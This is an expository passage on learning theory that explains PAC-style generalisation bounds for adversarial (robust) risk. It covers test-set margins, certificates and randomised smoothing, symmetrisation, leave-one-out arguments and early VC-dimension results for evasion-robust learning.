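# Generalisation bounds for adversarial risk in PAC learning

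## Adversarial loss and PAC learning: the background

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label, such as "bus", to an input, such as a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier mislabels it. According to Gourdeau's *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013, and Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently. In one early case, a small change to a picture of a school bus made the classifier label it "ostrich". Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars.

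The most successful practical defence, adversarial training, fits a model to altered versions of its training examples. The resulting model can withstand almost any alteration of the training examples and still fail on altered versions of new ones. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, try to determine when this will happen. Their standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

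### Inputs, labels and the adversary

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, which here is 0 or 1. Examples come independently from an unknown probability distribution P. The learner sees n of them and chooses a predictor h, a function from inputs to labels. It usually starts from a hypothesis class, a fixed set of candidate predictors such as all neural networks of a given shape.

Thresholds on a line are about the simplest class worth studying. The input x is a single number. For each value of a, the class contains one predictor h_a, which returns 1 when x ≥ a and 0 otherwise.

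The ordinary loss of h on (x, y) is 0 if h(x) = y and 1 if not. To bring in an adversary, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, use a perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs the adversary may put in its place. They ask only that U(x) never be empty. The standard choice for an input with D coordinates is the ℓ∞ ball of radius r:

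U(x) = { z : |z_j − x_j| ≤ r for every coordinate j }

On an image this lets every pixel value change by up to r, all of them at once if the adversary likes. On a line it is just the interval from x − r to x + r. The learner knows U but does not know which member of U(x) it will face, so it counts the worst:

adversarial loss of h on (x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise

Many papers call this the robust loss. With the threshold at a = 5 and inputs that can shift by up to r = 1, five examples have the following losses.

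| Input x | Label y | Inputs within reach | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average ordinary loss is 1/5 and the average adversarial loss is 3/5. The adversarial average can't be lower than the ordinary one if each U(x) contains x.

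The difference can reach 1, its maximum. Suppose P puts half its probability on (4.5, 0) and half on (5.5, 1). The threshold at 5 classifies both untouched inputs correctly, but the adversary can make it misclassify either one. The threshold a must exceed 5.5 to protect the input labelled 0 and be at most 4.5 to protect the one labelled 1. No threshold can protect both, so the lowest achievable average loss under attack is 1/2. More generally, a threshold can protect every input only if the two labels lie more than 2r apart.

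This definition requires the predictor to output the label of the original x at whatever point z the adversary chooses. Gourdeau calls it the constant-in-the-ball version and mostly studies an alternative, exact-in-the-ball, which compares the prediction at z with the true label of z. The two differ near a true boundary. If the true labels are given by a threshold at 5, and an adversary moves 5.5 down to 4.5, h_5 predicts 0. This is an error under the first definition, because the original label was 1, but it is correct under the second, because the true label of 4.5 is 0. The first definition makes sense when perturbations are too small to change what the input really is. A learner can also compute it from the labelled example alone, without knowing the true labels of nearby points, and most of the literature has adopted it.

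The adversary acts only at test time. Training examples are drawn clean from P, and the learner computes the worst alterations itself to measure its adversarial loss on them. Montasser and colleagues stress that this differs from learning on a training set that an adversary has corrupted. Gourdeau calls attacks at test time "evasion" and attacks during training "poisoning".

### Training, test and population risk

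The goal is a low population adversarial risk R(h), the expected adversarial loss of h on a fresh example from P. The learner cannot compute R(h) because P is unknown, but it can compute the training adversarial risk R̂(h), the average adversarial loss over its n training examples. The difference R(h) − R̂(h) is the adversarial generalisation gap.

The test adversarial risk is the same average computed over examples held out from training. In experiments, it is used to estimate R(h). The training adversarial risk is a less reliable estimate, because the learner chose h after seeing the training examples, and probably chose it because it did well on them.

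The obvious way to choose a predictor is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which selects a predictor in the class that minimises adversarial risk on the training data. When U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot alter the input, and RERM becomes ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Adversarial training is a heuristic version of RERM because, for a neural network, the searches for the worst alteration and the best weights are both approximate.

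A sample of two points is enough to show a gap between training and population adversarial risk. Let inputs labelled 0 be uniform over the interval from 0 to 4 and inputs labelled 1 uniform over 7 to 11, with the labels equally likely and r = 1 as before. Any threshold above 5 and up to 6 has zero population adversarial risk. Suppose the training sample is (2, 0) and (9, 1). ERM may return any threshold above 2 and up to 9, and RERM any threshold above 3 and up to 8. If RERM returns 8, the training adversarial risk is 0, but on fresh data the adversary can cause an error on every input labelled 1 between 7 and 9. The population adversarial risk, and therefore the gap, is 1/4. The same predictor's ordinary risk is only 1/8.

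### The PAC guarantee

No learner can produce a good predictor every time, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee therefore has two tolerances. "Approximately" refers to the target error ε, and "probably" refers to the failure probability δ, which is the chance of drawing a misleading sample.

- In the realisable case the class attains zero population adversarial risk under P. The learner must return a predictor ĥ with R(ĥ) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every such P.
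- In the agnostic case P can be anything. The learner must return ĥ with R(ĥ) ≤ R(h) + ε for every h in the class, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The sample complexity is the smallest n at which some learner meets the guarantee for every allowed distribution. It does not depend on P, so the guarantee is strong but also pessimistic, because a single hard distribution can determine the n required for all of them. Whether a problem is realisable also depends on the adversary. The distribution on 4.5 and 5.5 is realisable for thresholds under ordinary loss, but not when the adversary can shift inputs by 1.

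For thresholds it is easy to work out how many examples are enough. Whatever a is, the adversary has the same best move: push inputs labelled 1 down by r, and push inputs labelled 0 up by r. So the adversarial loss of a threshold is simply its ordinary loss on data shifted in this way. Suppose some threshold a* has zero adversarial risk. RERM can land too high by more than ε only if every shifted training input missed the stretch just above a* that carries probability ε. The chance that n examples all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). The same goes for the stretch just below. The total chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εn), and this drops to δ once

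n ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, 74 examples are enough, whatever the value of r.

For most classes, however, the adversary's best move depends on the predictor, so no single shifted data set captures the problem. Montasser and colleagues note that in general one cannot rewrite adversarial learning as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss.

### VC dimension and the ordinary rates

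The argument for thresholds relied on having only one number to learn. For general classes, we instead measure richness by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if its predictors can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Thresholds have d = 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points x₁ < x₂, no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0. Halfspaces, which divide D-dimensional space with a flat boundary and label the two sides differently, have d = D + 1. In the plane, they shatter the corners of any triangle but no set of four points. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no halfspace can give it one label and the other three the opposite label. If the four form a quadrilateral, no halfspace can give one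 label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair. For general D, Gourdeau gives the origin and the D unit vectors as a set that halfspaces shatter. Halfspaces cannot shatter a larger set because, by Radon's theorem, any D + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.

When d is finite, even an infinite class can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. Thresholds, for example, can label 20 distinct points in only 21 ways, out of more than a million possible. More generally, the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d can label n ≥ d points in at most (en/d)^d ways, which grows polynomially in n rather than exponentially.

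For ordinary loss, the sample complexity of a class of VC dimension d is, up to constant factors:

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give sample sizes of about 1,300 and 130,000, ignoring constant factors. The extra factor of 1/ε makes the second 100 times larger.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a construction that shows why the realisable case needs about d/ε examples. The construction takes d + 1 points that the class shatters, puts probability 1 − 4ε on one of them, and splits the remaining 4ε equally among the other d, the rare points. Because the class shatters the points, the labels of some rare points give no information about the labels of the rest, so the learner can only guess the labels it has not seen. Its guesses are wrong half the time,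 so it must see roughly half of the rare points to bring its error down to ε. Only a fraction 4ε of examples land on rare points, so the learner needs at least about d/(8ε) examples. In the agnostic case, the labels can also be noisy. The learner may then have to distinguish a coin biased towards heads by ε from one biased towards tails by ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

The upper bounds took longer to settle, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved that ERM learns in the realisable case from (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where the d term is too large by a factor of log(1/ε). Steve Hanneke removed that factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by using a different learner. For some classes, ERM needs the extra factor. Bounds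 that Talagrand published in 1994 show that ERM is optimal in the agnostic case without the extra factor, even though that case is harder.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) observe in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that the adversarial problem is the ordinary one when the perturbation map is the identity, so a bound that covers every perturbation map cannot beat the ordinary lower bounds. A particular map can still make the problem easier. For example, if U(x) always contains every input, any non-constant predictor has adversarial loss 1 on every example, so the learner only needs to consider the constant predictors, of which there are at most two.

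### Proper learners and uniform convergence

Hanneke's learner is improper. A proper learner, such as ERM or RERM, must output a predictor from the hypothesis class, while an improper one may output something else, typically a majority vote over several predictors from the class. For thresholds the vote adds nothing, since the majority of three thresholds is the middle one. But the majority vote of three halfspaces in the plane can have a bent boundary, which no single halfspace has. In ordinary learning, being improper removes at most that logarithmic factor. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that with an adversary, some classes can be learned only improperly.

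The usual argument for RERM goes through uniform convergence, which means that training and population risk are close for all predictors in the class at once. Suppose they differ by at most ε/2 for every h. Let ĥ be the predictor RERM returns and h any other in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ R(h) + ε

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training risk, and the outer two follow from uniform convergence. Together, the three steps give the agnostic guarantee.

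A hypothesis class with finite VC dimension d has uniform convergence for ordinary loss. Uniform convergence for adversarial loss depends instead on the VC dimension of the adversarial loss class, which consists of the adversarial loss functions of all predictors in the hypothesis class. If that dimension is finite, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) learns the hypothesis class with a sample size that grows linearly with the dimension. This dimension is 1 for thresholds under shifts, the same as for the thresholds themselves, but for other classes it can be far larger than d.

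Experiments also give some reason for concern. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites cases in which adversarial training produced models with low training adversarial risk but high population adversarial risk. When does the training risk predict the population risk, and how large must the sample size n be before it does?

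## How a fresh sample stands in for the population

Since P is unknown, every bound on the population adversarial risk R(h) must rely on a finite sample. The simplest choice is a real test set. Proofs about training risk instead use a hypothetical second sample, or hold out each training example in turn and test on it.

A fresh sample can stand in for the population because, for a fixed predictor h, the adversarial loss on an example (x, y) depends only on that example. This is true even though computing the loss may mean searching infinitely many inputs in U(x), and even if the adversary knows h and exploits it. The losses on independent examples are therefore independent, and each equals 1 with probability R(h). Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use the same fact for losses between 0 and any constant B. The worst-case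 loss over U(x) stays in that range, so the standard generalisation theorem applies directly to the adversarial loss class.

### The held-out test set

Let L₁, …, L_m be the adversarial losses of h on m test examples. Each lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R(h). Hoeffding's lemma says that for any such variable L and any s > 0,

E[exp(s(L − R(h)))] ≤ exp(s²/8)

Since the losses are independent, the corresponding expectation for the sum of all m deviations is at most exp(ms²/8). By Markov's inequality, the chance that this sum reaches mt is at most exp(ms²/8 − smt). The choice s = 4t makes this smallest and gives exp(−2mt²). The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, so the test adversarial risk R_test(h) satisfies

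Pr[ |R_test(h) − R(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin of error:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The test set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 examples. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0136, or about ±1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving this margin takes 40,000 examples. The formula does not include the number of coordinates D, the radius r or the size of the network. For a one-sided bound, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ), and the margin for 10,000 examples falls to 1.2 points.

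Comparing several models on one test set requires a wider margin of error. If each of M models has probability δ/M of a misleading result, the chance that any of them has one is at most δ, and the margin becomes √(ln(2M/δ)/(2m)). For 10,000 test examples, this is ±2.0 points with 100 models and ±3.0 points with a million. The margin grows slowly because M is inside the logarithm, but M can be the number of models compared only if those models do not depend on the test set. If a developer looks at the results and trains another model in response, M has to include every model the developer might have trained had the results been different.

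The interval is invalid on training data for a similar reason. Hoeffding's inequality requires a predictor that does not depend on the examples, but ĥ depends on the training examples. Suppose 1,000 predictors each have population adversarial risk 1/2 and err independently of one another. On ten training examples, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making no errors, so there is a 62% chance that at least one makes none. If the learner picks such a predictor, the training adversarial risk is 0, but the population adversarial risk is still 1/2.

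Yin and colleagues cite a ResNet, a common type of image network, that reached about 96% adversarial accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set after adversarial training, but only 47% on the test set. The gap is about 49 points, whereas the formula would give a margin of ±0.6 points for the 50,000 training images.

### Attacks and certificates

For a threshold on a line, checking both ends of the interval U(x) gives the adversarial loss. For a neural network, searching U(x) exactly is usually too hard, so people compute either an attack or a certificate on each test example.

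An attack searches for an input in U(x) that h misclassifies. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the network's loss and brings it back whenever it leaves U(x). If the attack finds an error, the adversarial loss is 1. If it finds none, the loss may still be 1, because the attack may have missed an error. For example, with the threshold at 5 and the five examples tabulated earlier, an attack that only moves inputs down by 1 finds the errors on 5.5 and 3 but misses the one on 4.5, which requires a move up. The average loss under this attack is 2/5, but the true adversarial average is 3/5.

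A certificate is a procedure that either proves that h gives every point in U(x) the same label or returns no proof. The corresponding loss is 0 if the proof succeeds and the label is correct, and 1 otherwise. Exact methods, which always determine whether the label is constant on U(x), exist for small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had yet scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Larger networks need conservative certificates, which sometimes return no proof even though no harmful perturbation exists.

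On every example, then,

attack loss ≤ adversarial loss ≤ certificate loss

and the averages over P come in the same order. For a fixed h, the attack and certificate losses are also functions of one example, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them too. Each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)):

- R(h) ≥ average attack loss on the test set − t
- R(h) ≤ average certificate loss on the test set + t

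Only the certificate can support a claim that a classifier is robust. Adding t to the attack average gives an upper bound on the risk from that attack alone, and Cohen and colleagues list several defences that seemed to work until someone built a stronger attack. If an attack produced the 47% accuracy above, the population adversarial risk is at least 51.8% with 95% confidence, but it could be as high as 100%.

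Certificates do not solve the problem of testing on training data. Yin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that work on provable defences usually minimised a certified bound on the training error and gave no guarantee for new examples.

### Certified test accuracy in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a way to certify large networks. It takes any base classifier f and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise. Here U(x) is a Euclidean (ℓ2) ball, which limits the total length of the adversary's change.

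Suppose that f gives its most likely label to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p > 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives this label everywhere within distance

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Their proof works out which f would be the most fragile. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the adversary's move. For this f, a move of length v reduces the probability of the top label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − v/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as v < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

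Because p cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, a procedure called CERTIFY estimates it. The procedure picks a likely top label from 100 noisy copies of x, runs f on 100,000 more, and computes a lower confidence bound that exceeds p with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above 1/2, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius, and otherwise it abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

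The certified test accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test examples that g labels correctly throughout the ball of radius r. What one observes is Y/m, where Y counts the examples on which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues call this the approximate certified accuracy, because each example on which g is wrong or fragile has a chance of up to α of passing anyway. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise in CERTIFY,

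certified accuracy ≥ ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α)

The α inside the brackets allows for the expected share of false certificates, and the two terms after it allow for an unlucky excess.

This correction covers only a fixed set of test images, so a bound for the population also requires subtracting the Hoeffding margin. The table includes both the correction and the margin for r = 0.5, with α = ρ = 0.001 and 95% confidence for the Hoeffding step. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

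| | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 500 |
| Approximate certified accuracy | 43% | 49% |
| After the correction for CERTIFY | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| After the Hoeffding margin | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Upper bound on population adversarial risk | 58.4% | 57.5% |

Cohen and colleagues found the correction negligible and left it out of their main results. Sampling error matters more, especially with only 500 images. The table also applies only if σ was chosen before the test results were known. Choosing the best of the four noise levels Cohen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 would widen the Hoeffding margin from 1.2 points to 1.5.

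The true risk of g may be far below these bounds. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives every input the same label, so no perturbation can change the label, yet the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero. The bounds also apply only to g, not to the underlying network f.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) hold out 15% of the 200 examples in each task to compute population-level certificates for language models. These certificates cover random changes to a prompt rather than worst-case ones. Those 30 examples give a one-sided 95% Hoeffding margin of 22 percentage points.

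### The ghost sample

A test set is for judging a predictor after training. Proving in advance that RERM will work usually requires uniform convergence, and dividing δ among the predictors doesn't work when there are infinitely many of them.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by comparing the training sample with a second sample of n independent examples from P. It is known as a ghost sample because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody needs to draw it in practice. Write R̂′(h) for the average adversarial loss of h on the ghost sample. The symmetrisation inequality states that, when n ≥ 1/t²,

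Pr[ some h has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ] ≤ 2 Pr[ some h has R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t/2 ]

*On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves this one-sided form, which is specialised here to losses between 0 and 1. If the training sample is misleading, some h has a gap of at least t. We can choose one such h using only the training sample, so it is a fixed predictor with respect to the ghost sample. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that its ghost average falls t/2 or more below R(h) is at most 1/(1 + nt²), which is at most 1/2 when nt² ≥ 1. So, given a misleading training sample, the ghost average exceeds the training average by t/2 or more at least half the time. The probability of a misleading training sample is therefore at most twice the probability that some predictor's ghost average exceeds its training average by t/2 or more.

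The right-hand side no longer contains the population risk and depends only on 2n examples. We pair each training example with the ghost example of the same index, then toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its members if the coin lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from P, so the swaps do not change their joint distribution.

With the 2n examples held fixed, only the coins are random. If h errs on ten of the ghost examples and on none of the training examples, the ten errors belong to ten different pairs, and the chance that all of them end up on the ghost side after random swaps is 1/1,024. More generally, by Hoeffding's inequality, the ghost average for any one predictor exceeds its training average by t/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/8).

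The swaps only rearrange losses that are already there. If two predictors have the same adversarial losses on all 2n examples, they give the same difference under every sequence of coin tosses, and one calculation covers both. Let N(2n) be the largest number of different loss patterns that the class can produce on 2n examples. Adding up the failure probabilities over patterns instead of predictors gives

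Pr[ some h has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ] ≤ 2 N(2n) exp(−nt²/8)

There are never more than 2^(2n) patterns, even for an infinite class, but a count that large grows faster than the exponential term shrinks. The bound is useful when N(2n) grows much more slowly, for instance as a power of n. Thresholds under shifts produce at most 2n + 1 patterns. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound then guarantees that the gap is below 10.4 percentage points for all thresholds at once, including the one RERM returns. A test set of the same size gives a bound of 1.2 percentage points, but only for a single predictor.

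With an adversary, we must count patterns of loss rather than patterns of labels. Two predictors can agree on all 2n original inputs but differ elsewhere in the sets U(x), where the adversary can exploit one and not the other. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings of the original inputs, so it does not limit N(2n) by itself. The first VC-dimension bounds for adversarial risk had to count the loss patterns another way.

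The random swaps also lead to a bound that involves no counting. The Rademacher complexity of the adversarial loss class on a sample is

Rad = E_σ [ largest value over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i · (adversarial loss of h on example i) ]

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It is high if, whatever the signs, some predictor in the class has losses that line up with them. In the version that Yin and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

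R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If the class can produce every loss pattern on the sample, Rad is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. Rad is 0 for a class with a single predictor. Rad improves on N(2n) because it depends on the actual sample and can take account of the size of a network's weights.

All these arguments require the event "some h has a large gap" to have a well-defined probability, which it may not have because it combines infinitely many events. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) proved that for ordinary error the ghost-sample event has a well-defined probability under weak conditions, roughly that measurable parameters describe the class and that the inputs lie in a reasonable space such as D-dimensional space. Adversarial loss adds a second infinite search, over U(x). Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that the worst cases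 over U(x) are measurable, and note that finite VC dimension does not guarantee this.

### Leaving one example out

The ghost sample controls every predictor in the class, including many that the learner would never return. Leave-one-out arguments look only at the learner's own output. Let A be any learning rule and draw n + 1 examples Z₁, …, Z_(n+1) from P. For each i, train A on the other n examples and compute the adversarial loss of the result on Z_i. The leave-one-out error is the average of these n + 1 losses. Its expectation is exactly the expected population adversarial risk of A after n examples:

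E[ R(A(Z₁, …, Z_n)) ] = E[ leave-one-out error on Z₁, …, Z_(n+1) ]

When i = n + 1, A's output is a fixed predictor given the first n examples, and Z_(n+1) is a fresh example, so the expected loss given those n examples is R(A(Z₁, …, Z_n)). Averaging over the first n examples gives the left-hand side. For any other i, we can move Z_i to the end of the list. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so the expected loss on Z_i is the same as on Z_(n+1). The average of all n + 1 terms therefore has this same expectation.

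This proof does not use the perturbation map. It also reduces a question about an unknown distribution to counting how many examples in a finite list the learner fails on when it trains on the rest.

For thresholds in the realisable case, the learner makes at most two leave-one-out mistakes. It shifts the inputs by r, as the adversary would, and puts its threshold halfway between the highest shifted input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Deleting any example other than these two doesn't move the threshold, which has zero adversarial loss on the deleted example. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most 2/(n + 1) on every realisable sample, and so is the expected population adversarial risk. With n = 74, this is 2.7%. (If one label is missing, the learner can place the threshold one unit beyond the nearest shifted input, and the argument still works.) The 2026 proofs for general VC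 classes give a learner that makes at most a constant times d leave-one-out mistakes, and Montasser uses the identity to turn that into a bound on expected adversarial risk.

A bound on the expected risk is weaker than a PAC guarantee. If the expected risk is 2.7%, Markov's inequality shows only that the probability of the risk exceeding 5% is at most 53%, whereas the direct calculation for thresholds showed that this probability is below 5% with the same 74 examples. The leave-one-out error is also impractical as a test for large networks, because it would require training a network n + 1 times.

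Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use exchangeability to certify a trained network's robustness with less computation. Their test evaluates the network once per image, compared with 1,950 times for a smoothing certificate in their ImageNet experiment. They adjust how cautious the test is on a separate calibration sample and treat the next, unseen input as one more member of that sample. To cover unseen inputs, the calibration sample must not overlap with the training data, because the network has already fitted the training points and they are no longer exchangeable with new ones. At radius 0.14, the single-evaluation test certified 56% of images, against 70% for smoothing. The target was that at most 5% of future inputs would pass the test when an adversary had changed their label. This guarantee is an average over calibration samples,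 so the rate can be higher for a particular sample.

To turn a bound on average risk into one that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train on the first t examples, test on example t + 1, and repeat this for many values of t. Each test loss is an unbiased estimate of the trained predictor's population risk. Given the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to have been the test example, so the expected test loss is exactly the leave-one-out error on those examples. Many such losses together concentrate around their expectations, unlike a single loss, and this controls the average risk of the predictors with high probability.

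## The first bounds through VC dimension (2015–2018)

The ghost-sample bound requires a limit on N(2n), the number of adversarial loss patterns on 2n examples. A finite class cannot produce more patterns than it has predictors, however many inputs the adversary can reach. The earliest result concerns finite classes but lets the learner mix predictors, which makes the problem harder.

### Finite classes and mixtures

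In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) give the example of a firm that awards bonuses based on employees' records. A manager who wants to reward friends might round their hours up. The firm needs a classifier that usually gives the right answer even on altered records. In their model, each input x has at most k altered versions, and the learner knows what they are.

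Feige and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture, which is a set of predictors with weights that add up to 1. The learner then classifies each input with a predictor drawn at random according to these weights. The adversary knows the mixture but not the draw. The loss on (x, y) is therefore the largest total weight of predictors that err at any single z in U(x).

Mixing predictors can reduce the adversarial loss. Suppose an input has three altered versions and the class has three predictors, each of which errs on a different version. Each predictor alone has adversarial loss 1 on this input, but an equal mixture of the three has loss 1/3.

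Feige and colleagues find a good mixture using only a program that performs ordinary ERM. Every altered version of a training example starts with the same weight. In each round, ERM returns the predictor with the lowest weighted error, and the algorithm increases the weight of every version on which that predictor erred. It then rescales the weights so that each original example counts equally. Later rounds therefore put more weight on the alterations that have caused the most errors so far. After 4n ln(k)/ε² rounds, an equal mixture of all the predictors is within ε of the best mixture on the training set.

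For this mixture to do as well on new data, their bound requires a sample of order

log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴

where |H| is the number of predictors in the class. Even a finite class has infinitely many mixtures, so the proof approximates each mixture by the plain average of N predictors drawn from it. About 1/ε² draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. There are at most |H|^N such averages, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them takes about N log|H|/ε² examples, which is where ε⁴ comes from. The published bound does not contain k. However, the average has to match the mixture at all k altered versions of an input at once, and allowing for this adds a factor of about log k that the proof leaves out.

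If the learner returns a single predictor, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the class give a sample size of ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²), which doesn't depend on k. For a million predictors and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 examples, while the formula for mixtures gives 2.7 million, ignoring constants.

### Mixtures from infinite classes

For infinite classes, log|H| has to give way to something finite. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, the journal version of a paper they first posted in 2018, keep the same game and use the VC dimension d. Their sample size is of order

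( kd · log^(3/2+α)(kd) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

for any α > 0, with a constant that depends on α. The dependence on ε improves from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², but the bound now grows slightly faster than linearly in k.

Their proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of the mixtures' losses. If the altered versions of each input are numbered from 1 to k, an adversary that always uses version j leaves an ordinary learning problem with relocated inputs. The losses of single predictors then have VC dimension at most d and Rademacher complexity at most a constant times √(d/n). Mixing predictors does not increase this complexity, because a weighted average cannot correlate with random signs more than its best member does. The real adversary takes the largest of the k losses, which, by a general theorem on Rademacher complexity, multiplies the bound by √k and some logarithmic factors. The result is about √(kd/n), which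 equals ε when n is about kd/ε².

The dependence on k changed between versions of the paper. The conference version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2019), gave k log k. In a preprint of February 2021, Attias and colleagues reported a mistake in one of the conference version's lemmas, repaired the proof with a theorem of Foster and Rakhlin, and stated the bound with √(kd). The journal version has kd, because the square root belongs in the Rademacher bound and solving that bound for n turns √(kd) into kd.

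For d = 10 and k = 1,000, kd is 10,000, while d ln k is about 69. In the doctoral thesis *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, Attias (2024) lists as an open question whether about d log k/ε² examples are enough for mixtures.

### Counting the altered inputs

A learner that returns a single predictor can achieve a log k dependence. A lemma in Attias, proved by a short counting argument, shows that if every U(x) has at most k members, the adversarial loss class has VC dimension at most of order d log k.

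Take any n labelled examples. Together they have at most nk altered versions. If two predictors agree on all of these points, the adversary can do exactly the same damage to both, so they have the same adversarial loss on every example. The number of loss patterns is therefore at most the number of ways the class can label nk points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this is at most

(enk/d)^d

To shatter the n examples, the class must produce all 2^n loss patterns. This requires 2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d, or

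n ≤ d log₂(enk/d)

The right-hand side grows much more slowly than the left because n appears there inside the logarithm, so the inequality fails once n is large enough. For k ≥ 2, it implies n ≤ 2d log₂(ek).

Some attacks realistically allow about a thousand alterations. For example, an adversary who can shift a picture by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically, and rotate it to any of 21 angles, has 7 × 7 × 21 = 1,029 choices. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the inequality holds for n = 153, where the right-hand side is 153.4, and fails for n = 154, where it is 153.5, so the class can shatter at most 153 examples.

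The same count gives N(2n) ≤ (2enk/d)^d in the ghost-sample bound. The last column of the table shows the resulting upper bound on the adversarial generalisation gap for d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Altered versions per input, k | Most examples the count allows the class to shatter | Limit on the gap, for all predictors at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 points |
| 1,000 | 153 | 12.1 points |
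| 1,000,000 | 260 | 14.2 points |

The row for k = 1 shows how loose the count is, since without an adversary the class can shatter only 10 examples. But the limit on the gap grows slowly with k, and a million alterations per input raise it by only about half.

With this VC dimension, the standard theory gives sample sizes for RERM:

- (d log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case
- (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case

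These are the ordinary rates for ERM with d log k in place of d.

### The adversarial VC dimension

The count treats the altered inputs as arbitrary points and ignores their geometry, even though using it gives a much better bound for some classes. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal derived such a bound for halfspaces in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018). They call their sample complexity bounds the first for PAC learning with an adversary at test time, although Feige and colleagues had covered finite classes three years earlier.

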